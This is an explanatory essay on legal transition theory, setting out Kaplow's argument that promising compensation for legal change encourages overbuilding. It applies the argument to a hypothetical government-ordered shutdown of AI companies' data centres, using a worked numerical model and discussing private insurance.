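# Does Promising Compensation Encourage Overbuilding? Legal Transition Theory and the Case of an AI Shutdown

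## What is a legal transition, and who bears its losses?

Governments sometimes ban things they used to allow, and people who put money into those things lose it. A government might one day order AI companies to stop training or running advanced systems because of an urgent danger (an emergency shutdown). Should it promise now to pay them for their losses? A promise could make the order easier to give, since the companies would have less reason to fight it. It could also encourage them to build more of what the government may later have to switch off. Scholars of legal transition theory, a field on the border of law and economics, have studied the general problem since the 1970s, mostly using tax breaks and land as examples.

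A legal transition is a change in government policy that alters the value of investments made before the change. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor whose work dominates the field, defines transitions very broadly in *Transition Policy* (2003). He sees a transition issue whenever an act has future consequences and nobody knows for certain which law will govern them. A tax rise that everyone foresaw with certainty is therefore not a transition in this sense, because investors allowed for it from the start. A transition can also happen without a new law. If a ban becomes more likely, the assets it would affect may lose value immediately, so every shift in the perceived odds of a shutdown is a small transition for an AI company.

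Much of the debate depends on whether compensation is judged *ex ante*, before anyone knows whether the government will act, or *ex post*, afterwards. A payment that seems decent ex post may have changed what people did ex ante through moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, people who count on the state to pay for flood damage will build closer to the river.

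Transition relief is anything that softens the loss. Relief paid in money is compensation. Grandfathering exempts existing assets or activities from the new rule. A government can also delay the rule, phase it in, or apply only part of it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) points out that these forms are much alike to an investor deciding beforehand: a phase-in that cuts gains and losses by half works like fifty percent compensation for losers combined with a fifty percent windfall tax on winners. Their effects differ once the rule is in force. Exempting existing makers of a dangerous product, or delaying the rule, lets the danger continue, while an immediate ban with compensation ends it. In an emergency shutdown, the systems that alarm the government would be the ones already running, so an exemption or a long delay would defeat the order, and compensation is almost the only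 form of relief left.

### How a rule for the future changes the past

Lawyers traditionally worried about retroactive laws, which expressly change the legal status of things people have already done, and worried much less about laws that apply only from now on. In *Legal Transitions* (1977), a study of income tax reform, the tax scholar Michael Graetz attacked that distinction. Kaplow illustrates the point with an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. After the first year, a tax rule changes for later years only. The change is not formally retroactive, but it applies to twenty-nine of the thirty years of returns, and the investor cannot go back and choose differently.

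If the investment pays $100 a year and the new tax takes 30 percent, an openly retroactive tax would cost the investor $900 over the thirty years, and the "prospective" one would cost $870 (leaving aside interest). The most common real example in the literature, the federal income tax exemption for interest on US state and local government bonds, has the same structure. Someone who bought a thirty-year bond last year would lose nearly all of the benefit if Congress repealed the exemption tomorrow.

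People pay for a machine, a bond or professional training according to what they expect it to earn, so a law that cuts future earnings also cuts the present value of something they already own. Graetz (1985), in *Retroactivity Revisited*, concludes that all changes in tax law, and probably in economic law generally, are retroactive in this sense. An order that AI companies stop tomorrow would wipe out much of what they had hoped to earn from data centres they have already built, though it would not affect last year's revenue.

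Graetz still allowed for relief in some cases. If the label "retroactive" cannot be used to identify who deserves it, another criterion is needed, and he proposed the size of the loss. For large losses, he thought delayed or phased-in rules would often be better than grandfathering, which postpones the benefits of reform and adds complexity.

### An uneven practice

In practice, governments follow no single principle. In the United States, the government must pay in full for land it takes. New tax rules often apply only going forward, and Congress has usually also exempted income from transactions made before the change. Courts, by contrast, treat a new rule of accident liability as law they have found rather than made, so they apply it to past conduct and grant no relief. When the government changes its spending priorities, the people harmed generally bear the loss themselves unless they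 successfully lobby for relief.

Kaplow uses the decision to go to medical school to show how far the problem extends. The payoff depends on future tax rates, Medicare reimbursement, immigration rules for doctors, malpractice law and much else, and most of these can change without any promise of relief to the doctor.

The law treats even losses to land inconsistently. *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (Michelman, 1967), a long study of when governments should pay for the losses they cause, gives several examples. If military jets fly low over someone's land and spoil the enjoyment of it, the government owes compensation. But some courts had held that it owes nothing if the same jets pass just to one side and do the same harm. Kaplow thinks such variation justifies at least a weak presumption that similar losses should get similar treatment, until someone gives a good reason for treating them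 differently.

### The older case for paying

Before Graetz, economists who wrote about transitions tended to favour compensation. Martin Feldstein, writing on tax reform in 1976, gave two of the main reasons. The first was efficiency, because people who fear that tax law will change take wasteful precautions. The second was horizontal equity, the principle that equals should be treated equally. Feldstein took this to mean that two people who would have been equally well off under the old tax should also be equally well off under the new one. Repealing the tax exemption for municipal bonds violates this principle, because if two investors were indifferent between tax-free municipal bonds and taxable corporate ones, the one who happened to pick the municipal bonds ends up poorer.

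Michelman wrote about public projects and land use. Moving resources to a better use can benefit society overall and still leave some people worse off. Compensation spreads their loss across all taxpayers. For Michelman, the right test is whether it would be fair to carry out the measure while refusing a particular claim for compensation. He thought legislatures and agencies should apply this test instead of leaving the matter to courts. The US Supreme Court expressed a similar idea in *Armstrong v. United States*, where it read the Constitution as barring government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the whole public ought to carry.

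Another argument concerned reliance. Edwin Cohen, the Treasury's top tax policy official early in the Nixon administration, described the major tax preferences as "standing invitations for taxpayers to erect new buildings, drill for oil" or give to charity. He argued that the government should not abruptly withdraw these invitations from people who had accepted them.

Kaplow challenged all of this in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that uncertainty about what government will do is in many respects like any other uncertainty a business faces, and that society normally leaves markets to balance protection from risk against the incentive to be careful. Government relief therefore looks less efficient than no relief. Adler, in *Legal Transitions* (2003), credits the article with overturning the conventional wisdom. Kaplow's conclusion holds only where the new rule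 is desirable, however, and he attached other qualifications that readers often dropped. He later conceded that "excessive exuberance or carelessness" in the original had caused some of the misreading.

Of the older arguments, Feldstein's point about uncertainty holds up least well against this attack. Graetz replied that shifts in taste and technology also impose large and unpredictable losses, that no economist concludes from this that market losses are inefficient, and that there is no evident reason to treat losses caused by legislation differently.

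Horizontal equity is more intuitively appealing, but it is hard to state. Kaplow (1985), in *Horizontal Equity*, notes that few people are exactly equal to begin with, so the basic principle applies to almost nobody, and attempts to extend it give strange results. One published index, by the economist Mervyn King, measures unfairness by whether a reform changes people's rank order. If A starts one cent richer than B and ends with twice B's income, the index is zero. If A starts one cent poorer and still ends with twice B's income, the index is 0.67 for each of them.

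The general appeal to fair burdens holds up better. Kaplow objects that it needs a baseline for what counts as an unfair share, and that what remains is better analysed as a problem of risk. The analogy with a wrongdoer who must repair the damage also works poorly, since a government that bans a dangerous product has arguably done nothing wrong. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, accepts that last point and still defends payment. It argues that when a community takes someone's property, payment by the community helps to make the transfer legitimate. Payment by a private insurer would cover the loss but would not help to legitimate the transfer. The article limits the duty to pay to takings rather than every cost of legal change, so it supports compensating AI companies only if a shutdown counts as a taking.

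Fairness can also matter within Kaplow's own framework, which counts only people's well-being. If people feel wronged when the state ruins them without payment, that feeling is itself a harm. Kaplow accepts this but questions how strong the feeling would be if nobody expected payment and private insurance had developed to fill the gap. Adler adds that the feeling counts if well-being means getting what one prefers, but may not if well-being is judged by some objective standard.

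### Is reliance a circular argument?

Graetz and Kaplow both rejected the reliance argument as circular. Whether investors expect relief depends on whether governments normally give it, so their expectations cannot be used to choose the policy. Nor can investors claim a right to unchanging law, since everyone knows that legislatures exist to change it. Graetz added that people who bought a long-lived asset decades before anyone discussed reform seem to have the best claims, because they were the most surprised. Yet even if they had known of the change when they bought, it might hardly have affected the price they paid, because it was so far off.

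The fullest reply, Hasen's (2010) *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, comes from outside welfare economics. It accepts the circularity point as far as it goes, but denies that the older writers' arguments were circular to any great extent. Cohen wanted protection for particular tax preferences, and in the same statement to Congress recommended other changes that would apply from that day.

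Hasen then argues that the case for protecting reliance does not depend on expectations alone. Market changes simply happen, but law in a self-governing society rests on consent, and an announced rule can guide conduct only if people have reason to believe it is the real rule. Many laws therefore resemble conditional promises, and whether the government owes relief depends on why it changed the law. If Congress repeals the bond exemption because it unexpectedly needs revenue, investors have no complaint, since they took the risk that circumstances would change. But relief is generally due if the facts are the same and the same Congress changes its mind about encouraging the investment.

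Kaplow had already given a reason to resist this in 1997. A government that wants to bind itself can sign a long-term contract, and treating every law as a contract would take away its choice to offer a more flexible ongoing subsidy instead. Hasen's distinction is also hard to apply, because a legislature that has changed its mind can nearly always cite some new circumstance. Still, Hasen's reply establishes that reliance can matter where the state has actively solicited an investment. It gives less support to AI companies facing an emergency shutdown, because a newly discovered danger is a very clear change of circumstances. A company would need to show that the government had invited it to build when it already knew of that danger.

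An economic argument related to reliance avoids this circularity. Shavell (2008) argues that people's past compliance with a rule can reduce the net social benefit of changing it. A factory that has already paid for the equipment the old rule required may have to pay again under a new one, and the additional expense is a cost to society whatever the owner expected. This is a reason to keep legal rules more stable, but it does not by itself show that anyone should receive compensation when the rules change.

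### Gains as well as losses

Nearly all of these arguments concern losers, an imbalance Kaplow has criticized since 1986. Legal change creates winners just as readily. Repealing the tax exemption for municipal bonds would raise the value of other bonds, and a regulation that hurts one firm may enrich its competitor. If it is unfair for owners to bear losses that public policy causes, it is hard to see why other owners should keep the gains it causes. Kaplow observes that people who appeal to fairness say little about this.

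A windfall tax on gains discourages investment just as compensation for losses encourages it, and formal models often use the same equation for both, changing only the sign. So a government that compensates losses should, on the same principle, tax windfalls. In the basic case, Kaplow prefers to do neither. He allows that the symmetry is imperfect, since the two may affect public revenue differently, which can matter politically. Grandfathering tends to treat gains and losses alike automatically, because an exempt owner avoids the new rule's costs but also forgoes its benefits. Cash compensation does so only if the government also taxes windfalls.

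For AI, the gains left out could be large. If a shutdown stopped only the biggest systems, customers would move to companies just below the cutoff. Kaplow also counts unexpected inaction as a transition, so a company that invests under the threat of a shutdown makes a transition gain whenever the threat fades. A promise to pay for shutdown losses would normally let the company's owners keep that gain.

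## Why would expected compensation lead firms to build too much?

Kaplow argues against compensation by comparing a change in the law to a flood. People who build beside a river may lose the building. That risk should lead them to build less there than on higher ground, but not to stop altogether, since a riverside warehouse can be worth having even if it will not last. Owners who bear their own losses have good reason to get this balance right. If the government pays for flood damage, owners keep the earnings from dry years while taxpayers bear the losses in wet ones, so owners build too much. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it, and Kaplow calls this effect "an externality of sorts".

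A product that may turn out to be dangerous raises the same problem. Suppose a company is considering building a factory for a product that has a fifty percent chance of being dangerous, in which case the government will ban it. If the company expects no relief, it will invest cautiously, because half the time it will earn nothing and may lose its investment. If it expects full compensation, it will build as if the product were certain to be safe, because it will get a return either way. But compensation doesn't make the product any less likely to be dangerous. If the product is banned, a factory that can make nothing else is useless, and the labour and materials used to build it are wasted no matter who bears the financial loss. Kaplow concludes that transition relief "does not correct an externality; it creates one."

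Graetz had already likened losses from legislation to market losses. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow (1989) argues that almost any policy change has a market counterpart that would affect investors in the same way. For example, deregulation that lets in new rivals costs an established firm as much as rivals who arrive on their own. If repaying market losses would encourage overbuilding, so would repaying losses from deregulation. The comparison covers only how investors respond. Kaplow accepts that governments and markets differ in other ways, mainly because a government may act badly.

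Kaplow argues that a promise of compensation leads companies to overbuild even if the government would make the same decisions without it, because they anticipate the money when they decide what to build. The benefit of refusing to pay is that companies build fewer things that will go to waste. The money saved by the treasury isn't itself a benefit, since compensation only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders.

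### Kaplow's model

The 1989 paper puts the argument into symbols. An investor chooses an amount of investment, k, before knowing whether the government will act. Everyone knows the probability, p, that it will. After subtracting the cost of building, the investment brings a benefit of b₀(k) if the government does nothing and bₐ(k) if it acts. The loss that government action causes is therefore Δb = b₀ − bₐ. Kaplow assumes that society gains or loses exactly what the investor does. A prime mark (′) stands for the effect of one more small unit of investment, so b₀′ is the net benefit that unit adds if the government does nothing.

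Society does best when investment yields the highest expected return. The investor should therefore keep adding units until the last one contributes nothing on average:

(1 − p)·b₀′ + p·bₐ′ = 0

Now suppose the government promises to pay a share g of the loss, where g = 0 means no compensation and g = 1 means full compensation. It raises the money through a lump-sum tax, a tax whose amount does not depend on how much any particular investor builds. Each extra unit of investment now increases the payment the investor can expect by p·g·Δb′. The investor counts this as part of the return and stops at a different point:

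(1 − p)·b₀′ + p·bₐ′ = −p·g·Δb′

When government action lowers the return on an extra unit, as a ban does, Δb′ is positive and the right-hand side is negative. The investor therefore keeps adding units that, on average, lose money for society. The right-hand side is zero only if g is zero. Kaplow proves that paying no compensation is the single best policy in this model, and that waste increases steadily as g rises towards full compensation.

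The tax does not correct the overbuilding, even if investors as a group pay in tax exactly what they expect to receive in compensation, because each investor's tax bill is the same however much they build. Kaplow's full model also lets cautious investors buy private insurance, whose price can rise with the size of the investment. But investors overbuild even if they don't fear risk and care only about average returns, which he thinks is roughly true of the diversified shareholders who own most large corporations.

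To show how taking away gains discourages investment, Kaplow imagines a company that researches a terrorist threat before the government starts to subsidise such research. If the government then reserves the subsidy for newcomers, it takes away part of the reward for foresight in the circumstances where it was most valuable. Companies that expect this will do too little research in advance.

### A worked example

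Suppose an AI company is choosing the size, k, of a data centre. If there is no shutdown, the data centre is worth 10k − k²/2, so each additional unit of size adds a little less value than the one before. If there is a shutdown, the data centre is worth nothing. Building it costs 4k either way.

In Kaplow's notation, b₀ = 6k − k²/2 and bₐ = −4k, and the loss from a shutdown is 10k − k²/2. Putting these into his second equation gives the size the company will choose:

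k = 10 − 4/(1 − p + pg)

If a shutdown were impossible, the company would build 6 units, and that would be the right amount. If the probability of a shutdown is p = 0.5 and the company expects no compensation, it builds 2. The data centre then costs 8 and has an even chance of being worth 18, so the expected net benefit to society is 1. With half the loss compensated, the company builds 4.67 units and the expected net benefit falls to about −0.8. With full compensation, it builds 6 and the expected net benefit is −3, so society would be better off with no data centre.

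| Probability of shutdown | No compensation | Half compensation | Full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | size 5.79, net benefit 15.92 | size 5.90, net benefit 15.92 | size 6, net benefit 15.90 |
| 0.2 | size 5, net benefit 10 | size 5.56, net benefit 9.88 | size 6, net benefit 9.60 |
| 0.5 | size 2, net benefit 1 | size 4.67, net benefit −0.78 | size 6, net benefit −3 |

With full compensation, the company builds 6 units however likely a shutdown is, because it receives the full value of the data centre whether or not one happens.

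Most of the money taxpayers lose in this example is a transfer to the company. At p = 0.5, taxpayers can expect to pay 21 (an even chance of paying 42), while the company's expected profit rises by 17, from 1 to 18. The remaining 4 is the cost of overbuilding. People may object to the transfer of 17 as unfair, but Kaplow's efficiency argument is only about the 4.

Promising to compensate firms for half of their loss still produces two-thirds of the extra building that promising full compensation would. It produces less than half of the waste, because the first extra units are nearly worth their cost and the last ones, which half compensation prevents, are the most wasteful. If the danger comes from the total amount of computing power, the extra building matters more than the waste.

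In this example, the company would build the same oversized data centre even if the government refunded only what it spent and not the profits it hoped for. A shutdown would end the company's revenue, but the refund would cancel its costs, so the company needs to consider only the case in which no shutdown comes, and in that case it wants 6 units. Taxpayers would pay less, an expected 12 instead of 21.

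### Why the probability of a shutdown matters so much

When the chance of a shutdown is only 5 percent, full compensation increases the size of the data centre from 5.79 to 6 units and reduces society's net benefit of nearly 16 by about 0.02. In this example, the loss equals 8p²/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a shutdown. While p is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the loss, which reaches 0.4 at p = 0.2 and 4 at p = 0.5. Once p reaches 0.6, the company should not build at all, but with full compensation it would still build 6 units.

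The exact numbers depend on the example, but the pattern comes from Kaplow's equation, in which p multiplies the share compensated. Promising compensation therefore does very little harm when the possibility is remote, but can do a great deal when investors already take it seriously.

Compensation for land causes less overbuilding than the theory might suggest, partly because, as the economists Miceli and Segerson (1998) point out in *Takings*, the chance that the government will physically take their land is probably close to zero for most owners. Few of them would build differently if the constitutional right to payment disappeared. Regulations that restrict land use are far more common, so the prospect of payment for those could affect building more. Kaplow expected the effect to be especially important when governments deregulated electricity, because deregulation had been a serious prospect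 for a long time. But regulators had controlled what the utilities built and may have pushed some of them into building inefficient plants, which complicated that case.

Because an AI company's chips will be out of date in a few years, the chance of a shutdown during those years matters much more to the company than the chance that a government will ever order one. A cluster of chips that is only useful for training the most advanced systems is also more exposed to a shutdown than ordinary servers are. If the company could sell its chips for other kinds of computing after a shutdown, both the company and society would recover some of the chips' value, and there would be a smaller loss to compensate.

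Companies decide how much to build based on how likely they think government action is, and they may be wrong. Kaplow considers the extreme case of investors who mistakenly think there is no chance of it. In the numerical example, they would build 6 units with or without a promise, so compensation would not make their decisions any worse. Kaplow thinks such mistakes are more likely among individuals than among firms. Still, if AI executives think a shutdown will never happen, a promise of compensation would hardly change how much they build, and refusing compensation would not make them more careful.

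Kaplow objects to an argument made by some tax scholars, that refusing relief saves the government nothing because investors who fear a change in the law will demand a larger subsidy at the outset. He replies that this takes the desired amount of investment as fixed, when the question is how much investment there should be. A country that wants data centres built on its own territory might reason the same way as the tax scholars about a promise of compensation. In the example, if there is an even chance that the data centre will have to close, the right size is 2 units. A subsidy or promise that keeps it at 6 produces 4 units too many, whatever it costs the treasury.

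### The same result for land

Before Kaplow's 1986 article, economists had reached a similar conclusion about eminent domain, the government's power to take land without the owner's consent. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) found what is called the no-compensation result: when the decision to take the land does not depend on how the owner uses it, paying the owner nothing is efficient and paying in full is not.

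Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, give a short derivation. An owner spends x dollars improving a piece of land, which will then have a market value of V(x). With probability p the government takes it for a public use worth B and pays the owner C(x). The owner must decide how much to spend before the government decides, and cannot get the money back. (An owner who could wait would simply build after learning that the land was safe.)

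From society's point of view, the best x maximises (1 − p)·V(x) + p·B − x. The last dollar spent should therefore add exactly one dollar to the expected value of the land in private use:

(1 − p)·V′ = 1

The owner instead maximises (1 − p)·V(x) + p·C(x) − x, which gives a different condition:

(1 − p)·V′ + p·C′ = 1

The two conditions match only if C′ is zero, meaning that the payment does not increase when the owner spends more. Paying nothing meets this requirement, but so does paying any fixed sum. Ordinary market-value compensation does not, because the payment rises when the owner builds more. The name "no-compensation result" is therefore slightly misleading, and much of the later work on how to design compensation relies on the fact that some forms of payment meet the requirement.

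The same reasoning applies to contracts. A buyer who is sure of full damages if the seller fails to deliver will spend on preparations as if delivery were certain. Miceli and Segerson call the logic of the no-compensation result "unassailable" and describe it as a direct application of the economics of insurance. Critics have mostly questioned the result's fairness or its assumptions.

One assumption is that p and B are fixed, so the owner cannot affect whether the government takes the land. Blume and colleagues found that if owners can influence the decision through their investments, neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient. AI companies might influence a shutdown decision this way, since a government may find it harder to close an industry that has become very large.

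The result also depends on who pays. In Miceli's model in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (2007), landowners themselves authorise how much land the government acquires, and they invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule. But the owners of AI companies would be only a small part of the public that ordered and paid for a shutdown, so their position is closer to the one Blume and colleagues describe.

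### When refusing to pay is not enough

A company that receives no compensation bears the loss of its assets, but it does not necessarily pay for the harm those assets did to other people before the government discovered it. If a product was dangerous all along, the company should have made less of it from the start. Kaplow therefore argues that the efficient policy is sometimes harsher than no relief, and that the government should also make companies pay for past harm, through the courts or a retroactive tax.

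The data centre example can include harm done before the shutdown. Suppose there is an even chance that the systems in the data centre are dangerous. If they are, they do harm of 1 to outsiders for each unit of size before the government discovers the danger and orders a shutdown. If they are safe, they do no harm. The average harm is then 0.5 per unit, so each unit costs society 4.5 instead of 4, and the efficient size falls from 2 to 1. A company that expects neither compensation nor liability will still build 2, and the expected net benefit to society will be zero. If the company knows it will have to pay for the harm once the danger is discovered, it will build 1, and the expected net benefit will be 0.25.

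The company only needs to have some idea of how likely its product is to prove dangerous, and to expect a bill if it does. Kaplow adds that this prospect gives companies a reason to investigate the danger and reduce it. That matters because companies often know more about their products than the government does, or could find out more easily. US law already works this way in some areas. Courts may hold a manufacturer liable for a hazard that nobody recognised when the product was made, and the Superfund law of 1980 makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste they left before the law existed.

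Kaplow limits the argument to cases where the government has learned something new about conditions that already existed. If the conditions have changed, a retroactive charge would be a mistake. Suppose a pollutant was harmless until farmers introduced a new strain of crop that it damages. The government should now restrict the pollutant, but the factories that released it earlier did no harm. Fear of a retroactive charge would have made them produce too little.

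Kaplow also discusses an intermediate case, in which a new study concludes that the government should have demolished a row of buildings twenty years ago to build a road. He argues that the efficient course is to demolish the buildings now, without compensating the owners for lost future earnings, but not to tax what the buildings have earned since then. Although the new information concerns the past, nobody built the road, so people kept using the buildings and the past earnings reflected real benefits.

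An AI shutdown could be either kind of case. If investigators found that existing systems had been causing unnoticed damage for years, Kaplow's reasoning would support charging the companies for it. If the danger arose only because the newest systems had crossed some threshold of ability, the older, weaker ones would have done no harm to charge the companies for.

Retroactive liability also has practical and philosophical problems. It gives the right incentive only if the company can pay. When the potential harm is greater than everything the company owns, the company can ignore the excess, just as it ignores losses that taxpayers have promised to cover. Adler doubts that we can always tell whether retroactivity improves overall well-being, even if it works as Kaplow expects. Some people pay fines they would otherwise have avoided, while others escape injuries they would otherwise have suffered,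 and Adler is unsure whether such outcomes can be ranked.

### What if the shutdown is a mistake?

Kaplow thinks this argument depends only partly on the government being right. Even if the government bans a harmless product, he thinks it is only partly true that it would have been better for companies not to worry about the ban.

Suppose a government responds to a false alarm by permanently shutting down AI systems that were safe. The data centres still stand idle, and the money spent on them is still wasted. If there was a real chance of this happening, it would have been better to build fewer of them. Kaplow makes the same point about a building that the government demolishes for a road, which is worth nothing afterwards whether or not the road was a good idea. The reason for the shutdown doesn't affect the best size in the data centre example either. If the chance of a shutdown is 0.5,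 the best size is 2 units, even if half of all shutdowns are mistakes.

It would be better still if the government did not order mistaken shutdowns, since the company could then build more. But unless the prospect of paying compensation makes the government more careful, compensation only means that more data centres will stand idle after a mistaken order.

Kaplow recognises that withholding relief also has a cost. Companies that fear a mistaken ban make less of the product before the ban comes, and people lose out if the product is useful. The argument against relief is also weaker for mistaken taxes and partial restrictions. A badly designed tax on a useful machine reduces what the owner earns without making the machine less useful to society. The owner's loss is therefore a poor guide to society's loss, and relief could undo some of the damage by keeping investment up. A complete shutdown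 is more like a demolition, because the asset stops producing anything.

If governments are right more often than not, discouraging investment in things they may ban is still beneficial on average, though less so than if they were always right. If they usually acted badly, the model would imply the opposite policy, and Kaplow notes that the ideal relief would then be to delay every reform forever. He considers it far-fetched that a government could refuse compensation for its good decisions and grant it for its bad ones, since a government able to tell them apart would presumably not make the bad ones.

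### The assumptions behind the result

In his basic analysis, Kaplow assumed that the government adopts only desirable reforms and that having to pay compensation does not affect which reforms it adopts. He made these assumptions to isolate one part of the problem, and did not claim that they described real governments. If a duty to pay made governments more careful, or made a necessary shutdown politically possible, those benefits would have to be weighed against the cost of overbuilding.

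The model also assumes that investors' private returns match the benefits to society. Harm to outsiders makes the efficient data centre smaller, as described above, but benefits to outsiders make it larger. Suppose each unit brings other people an average benefit of 0.5 that the company cannot charge for. At p = 0.5, the efficient size is then 3 instead of 2, and a promise to compensate one-seventh of the loss would lead the company to build exactly that much. However, compensation would be an odd way to support useful research, because the incentive would be strongest for the assets most likely to face a shutdown, while an ordinary subsidy could go directly to whatever produced the benefit.

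Finally, Kaplow assumes that investors know the government's compensation policy when they invest and that the government keeps to it. Otherwise, the government might be tempted to announce that it won't compensate companies, so that they build carefully, and then pay them anyway once the buildings are up. Kaplow doubts that a government could do this repeatedly, because investors would learn to expect the money.

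This last assumption is a particular problem for a policy that is only now being made. Kaplow warns that the best long-run policy may not be the right one for people who invested before the government had announced any policy. In principle, he suggests, a government whose promises everyone believed should announce that it will never again compensate anyone for a change in the law, while compensating people for whatever they lose because of that announcement. The payment would cover only existing investments, so it could not encourage more of them. For AI, the same distinction applies between data centres that already exist and those not yet built. A promise made today cannot change how much a company built last year, but it can affect whether the company keeps those assets in use and how much it builds next.

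## Can insurance and diversified ownership replace government compensation?

The argument about overbuilding leaves out one benefit of compensation, protection from ruinous losses. Risk-averse people, who would accept a lower average return to avoid the chance of a large loss, may turn down projects that are worth the risk on average. If the government were the only source of this protection, some overbuilding might be acceptable. Kaplow replies that private markets can offer the same protection without the overbuilding, because an insurer charges more when a customer builds more.

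### Insurance that charges for size

In the data centre example, with an even chance of a shutdown, the best size was 2 units. A shutdown would then cost the company 18. An insurer that covers the whole loss and only breaks even will charge 9, and the company will make a profit of 1 whether or not the shutdown happens. If the company builds 6 units instead, as it would with full compensation, the possible loss rises to 42 and the premium to 21, and the company is certain to lose 3. It therefore builds 2, as it would without insurance, but no longer bears any risk.

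An insurer that cannot see how much a customer has built can agree to pay a fixed sum if a particular event happens. Kaplow's example is a flood policy that pays according to how high the water rises. A policy might likewise pay the AI company 18 if the government orders a shutdown, regardless of the data centre's size. Like a fixed payment for land, this would not reward overbuilding.

The first of three propositions in Kaplow's 1989 paper is that private insurance can remove all the risk and leave investment at the efficient level if insurers can observe either the size of the investment or whether the government has acted. The best amount of government compensation is then zero.

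Kaplow's next proposition deals with insurers who can observe neither. Insurance then causes some moral hazard of its own, so the best policy covers only part of the loss. He proves that the government should still pay nothing. A larger private policy could give the same protection as any mixture of public and private cover. If customers don't buy the larger policy, it is because the extra protection is worth less to them than the extra moral hazard adds to the premium.

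According to the last proposition, if the government pays part of the loss, people buy some private insurance on top, but never enough to cover everything. (If the government pays the whole loss, they buy none.) Suppose the best private policy would cover 50 percent of losses, and the government decides to pay that 50 percent itself. Extra insurance encourages customers to build more, but taxpayers bear half of any additional loss, so the premium understates the cost of the extra cover. Customers therefore buy extra cover, which raises the total above 50 percent and increases overbuilding. Kaplow suggests that a government determined to pay partial relief might reduce the waste by banning this supplementary insurance.

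These results assume that premiums are fair and that writing policies costs nothing. Kaplow accepts that the cost of writing policies gives government compensation an advantage when a reform is unlikely, because private parties have to write contracts in advance for many reforms that never happen, while a government has to assess claims only if it acts. Two ways to address this are to cover many risks with a single policy and to spread the ownership of companies widely.

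### Who needs the insurance?

A shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies loses little if a ban ruins one of them, and may own another that gains from it, so they benefit little when a company buys insurance. Kaplow thinks this point is hard to overemphasise, because much of the effect of taxation, regulation and trade policy falls on large corporations.

Unlike diversified shareholders, executives depend on one company for their jobs and careers, so they may avoid risks that its shareholders would accept. *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* (Masur and Nash 2010) therefore argues that insurance against new regulation could be valuable even to a company with diversified owners. Smaller companies need it more because they cannot absorb a large loss themselves. Some measures, such as a major carbon tax, might be too costly even for large companies to absorb.

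### A market that barely exists

Yet Masur and Nash found no meaningful market for this insurance in the United States, and none for insurance against government takings. American companies can insure assets abroad against seizure by a foreign government, but these policies do not cover ordinary regulation. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, one of the two main providers Masur and Nash describe, excludes non-discriminatory measures that governments normally use to regulate their economies. A shutdown that applied equally to every AI company might well fall under that exclusion.

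Economists usually blame moral hazard for missing insurance markets. Masur and Nash think contracts for insurance against new regulation could deal with it, for example by paying a fixed $10 million if Congress enacts a carbon tax. An insured company might also stop lobbying against regulation, or even lobby for it to hurt competitors with less insurance. But an insurer could ban its customers from lobbying, and US disclosure laws would make the ban fairly easy to enforce.

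Another common explanation is adverse selection, which means that insurance tends to attract customers who privately know they are at high risk. Masur and Nash doubt that this is important for national regulation, because insurers could find out most of what companies know about the government's plans. They also don't think insurers need to fear that one new rule will produce too many claims at once, because an insurer could cover some companies in Iowa that use one chemical and some in New York that use another, and leave the remaining risks to its competitors.

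They conclude that the main obstacle is setting a price. A car insurer has records of millions of drivers, and last year's accidents are a good guide to this year's. But US regulators take just under a thousand significant actions a year, spread over many unrelated fields. Knowing that the Environmental Protection Agency regulated carbon monoxide in the 1970s is little help in predicting what it will do about carbon dioxide. Elections and scientific discoveries can change the odds suddenly, and officials make many of the important decisions in private.

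Masur and Nash consider whether the government could help, perhaps by making agencies publish their plans earlier, but expect only marginal gains. They conclude that any relief will have to come from the government. To leave less room for lobbying, they would often let the legislature decide whether to offer relief and an independent agency decide its form and recipients. They still hope that relief will be rare and do not claim that a missing market is enough to justify it. Their case for relief comes from other scholars, so the article is better evidence that the insurance is missing than that compensation would improve investment.

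### Should the state fill the gap?

Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld argued in 1984 that the government should compensate owners, at least for takings. Their article *Compensation for Takings* treats compensation as a rudimentary form of insurance, with the taxes that fund it as the premiums. Because private insurers do not offer this cover, owners who fear a loss may invest too little, and compensation can correct that.

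In the same year, the two economists and Perry Shapiro published the no-compensation result, which supports the opposite conclusion. Kaplow notes that the article with Shapiro largely ignores risk and the other plays down incentives, so neither weighs risk against incentives. Taxes also work poorly as insurance premiums because they do not rise when a taking becomes more likely. *Uncompensated Takings* adds that people who own no land pay them too, although they have nothing to insure.

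Kaplow accepts that insurance markets can fail, but he thinks the remedy may be compulsory insurance at a proper price. Suppose people build too much on a flood plain because they underestimate the danger. If they have to buy flood insurance, the premium will discourage overbuilding even if they never learn the true odds. Free compensation is a kind of compulsory insurance without premiums, so it lacks this deterrent. Compulsory insurance can also help with adverse selection, because low-risk customers cannot leave the market.

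Compulsory insurance would not solve the pricing problem that Masur and Nash describe, since someone would still have to estimate the chance of government action. However, even a rough premium would be higher for a large data centre than for a small one. Kaplow adds that, for hazardous products, moral hazard may be too great to justify much protection of any kind.

*Uncompensated Takings* questions whether replacing compensation with private insurance would achieve much, even if insurers sold it. Suppose an improvement costs $4,000 and will be worth $5,000 unless the government takes the land. Without compensation, it is worth building only if the chance of a taking is below 20 percent. The article doubts that ordinary owners could tell a 15 percent chance from a 25 percent one. If they can't, removing compensation would not improve their decisions. Even with compensation, owners who expect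 a taking have a good reason to build elsewhere, because the government generally pays for the building but not for the profits they lose while replacing it.

Private insurance would also have drawbacks. Each insurer would spread its risks over fewer people than the government can, and might go bankrupt. Owners or their insurers would have to estimate the odds of a taking for every planned improvement, although the government takes very few of them. Insurers would also lobby against takings, including useful ones, because they would have to pay for them.

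These points apply unevenly to AI. A landowner can escape a new road by building somewhere else, but moving a data centre within the country would not protect it from a national shutdown. AI companies also make a few very large investments, so they can afford to study the odds of a shutdown, even if their estimates are poor. Lobbying is a more serious danger, because an insurer that would owe billions of dollars after a shutdown would have a strong reason to oppose the order just when the government needed to act quickly.

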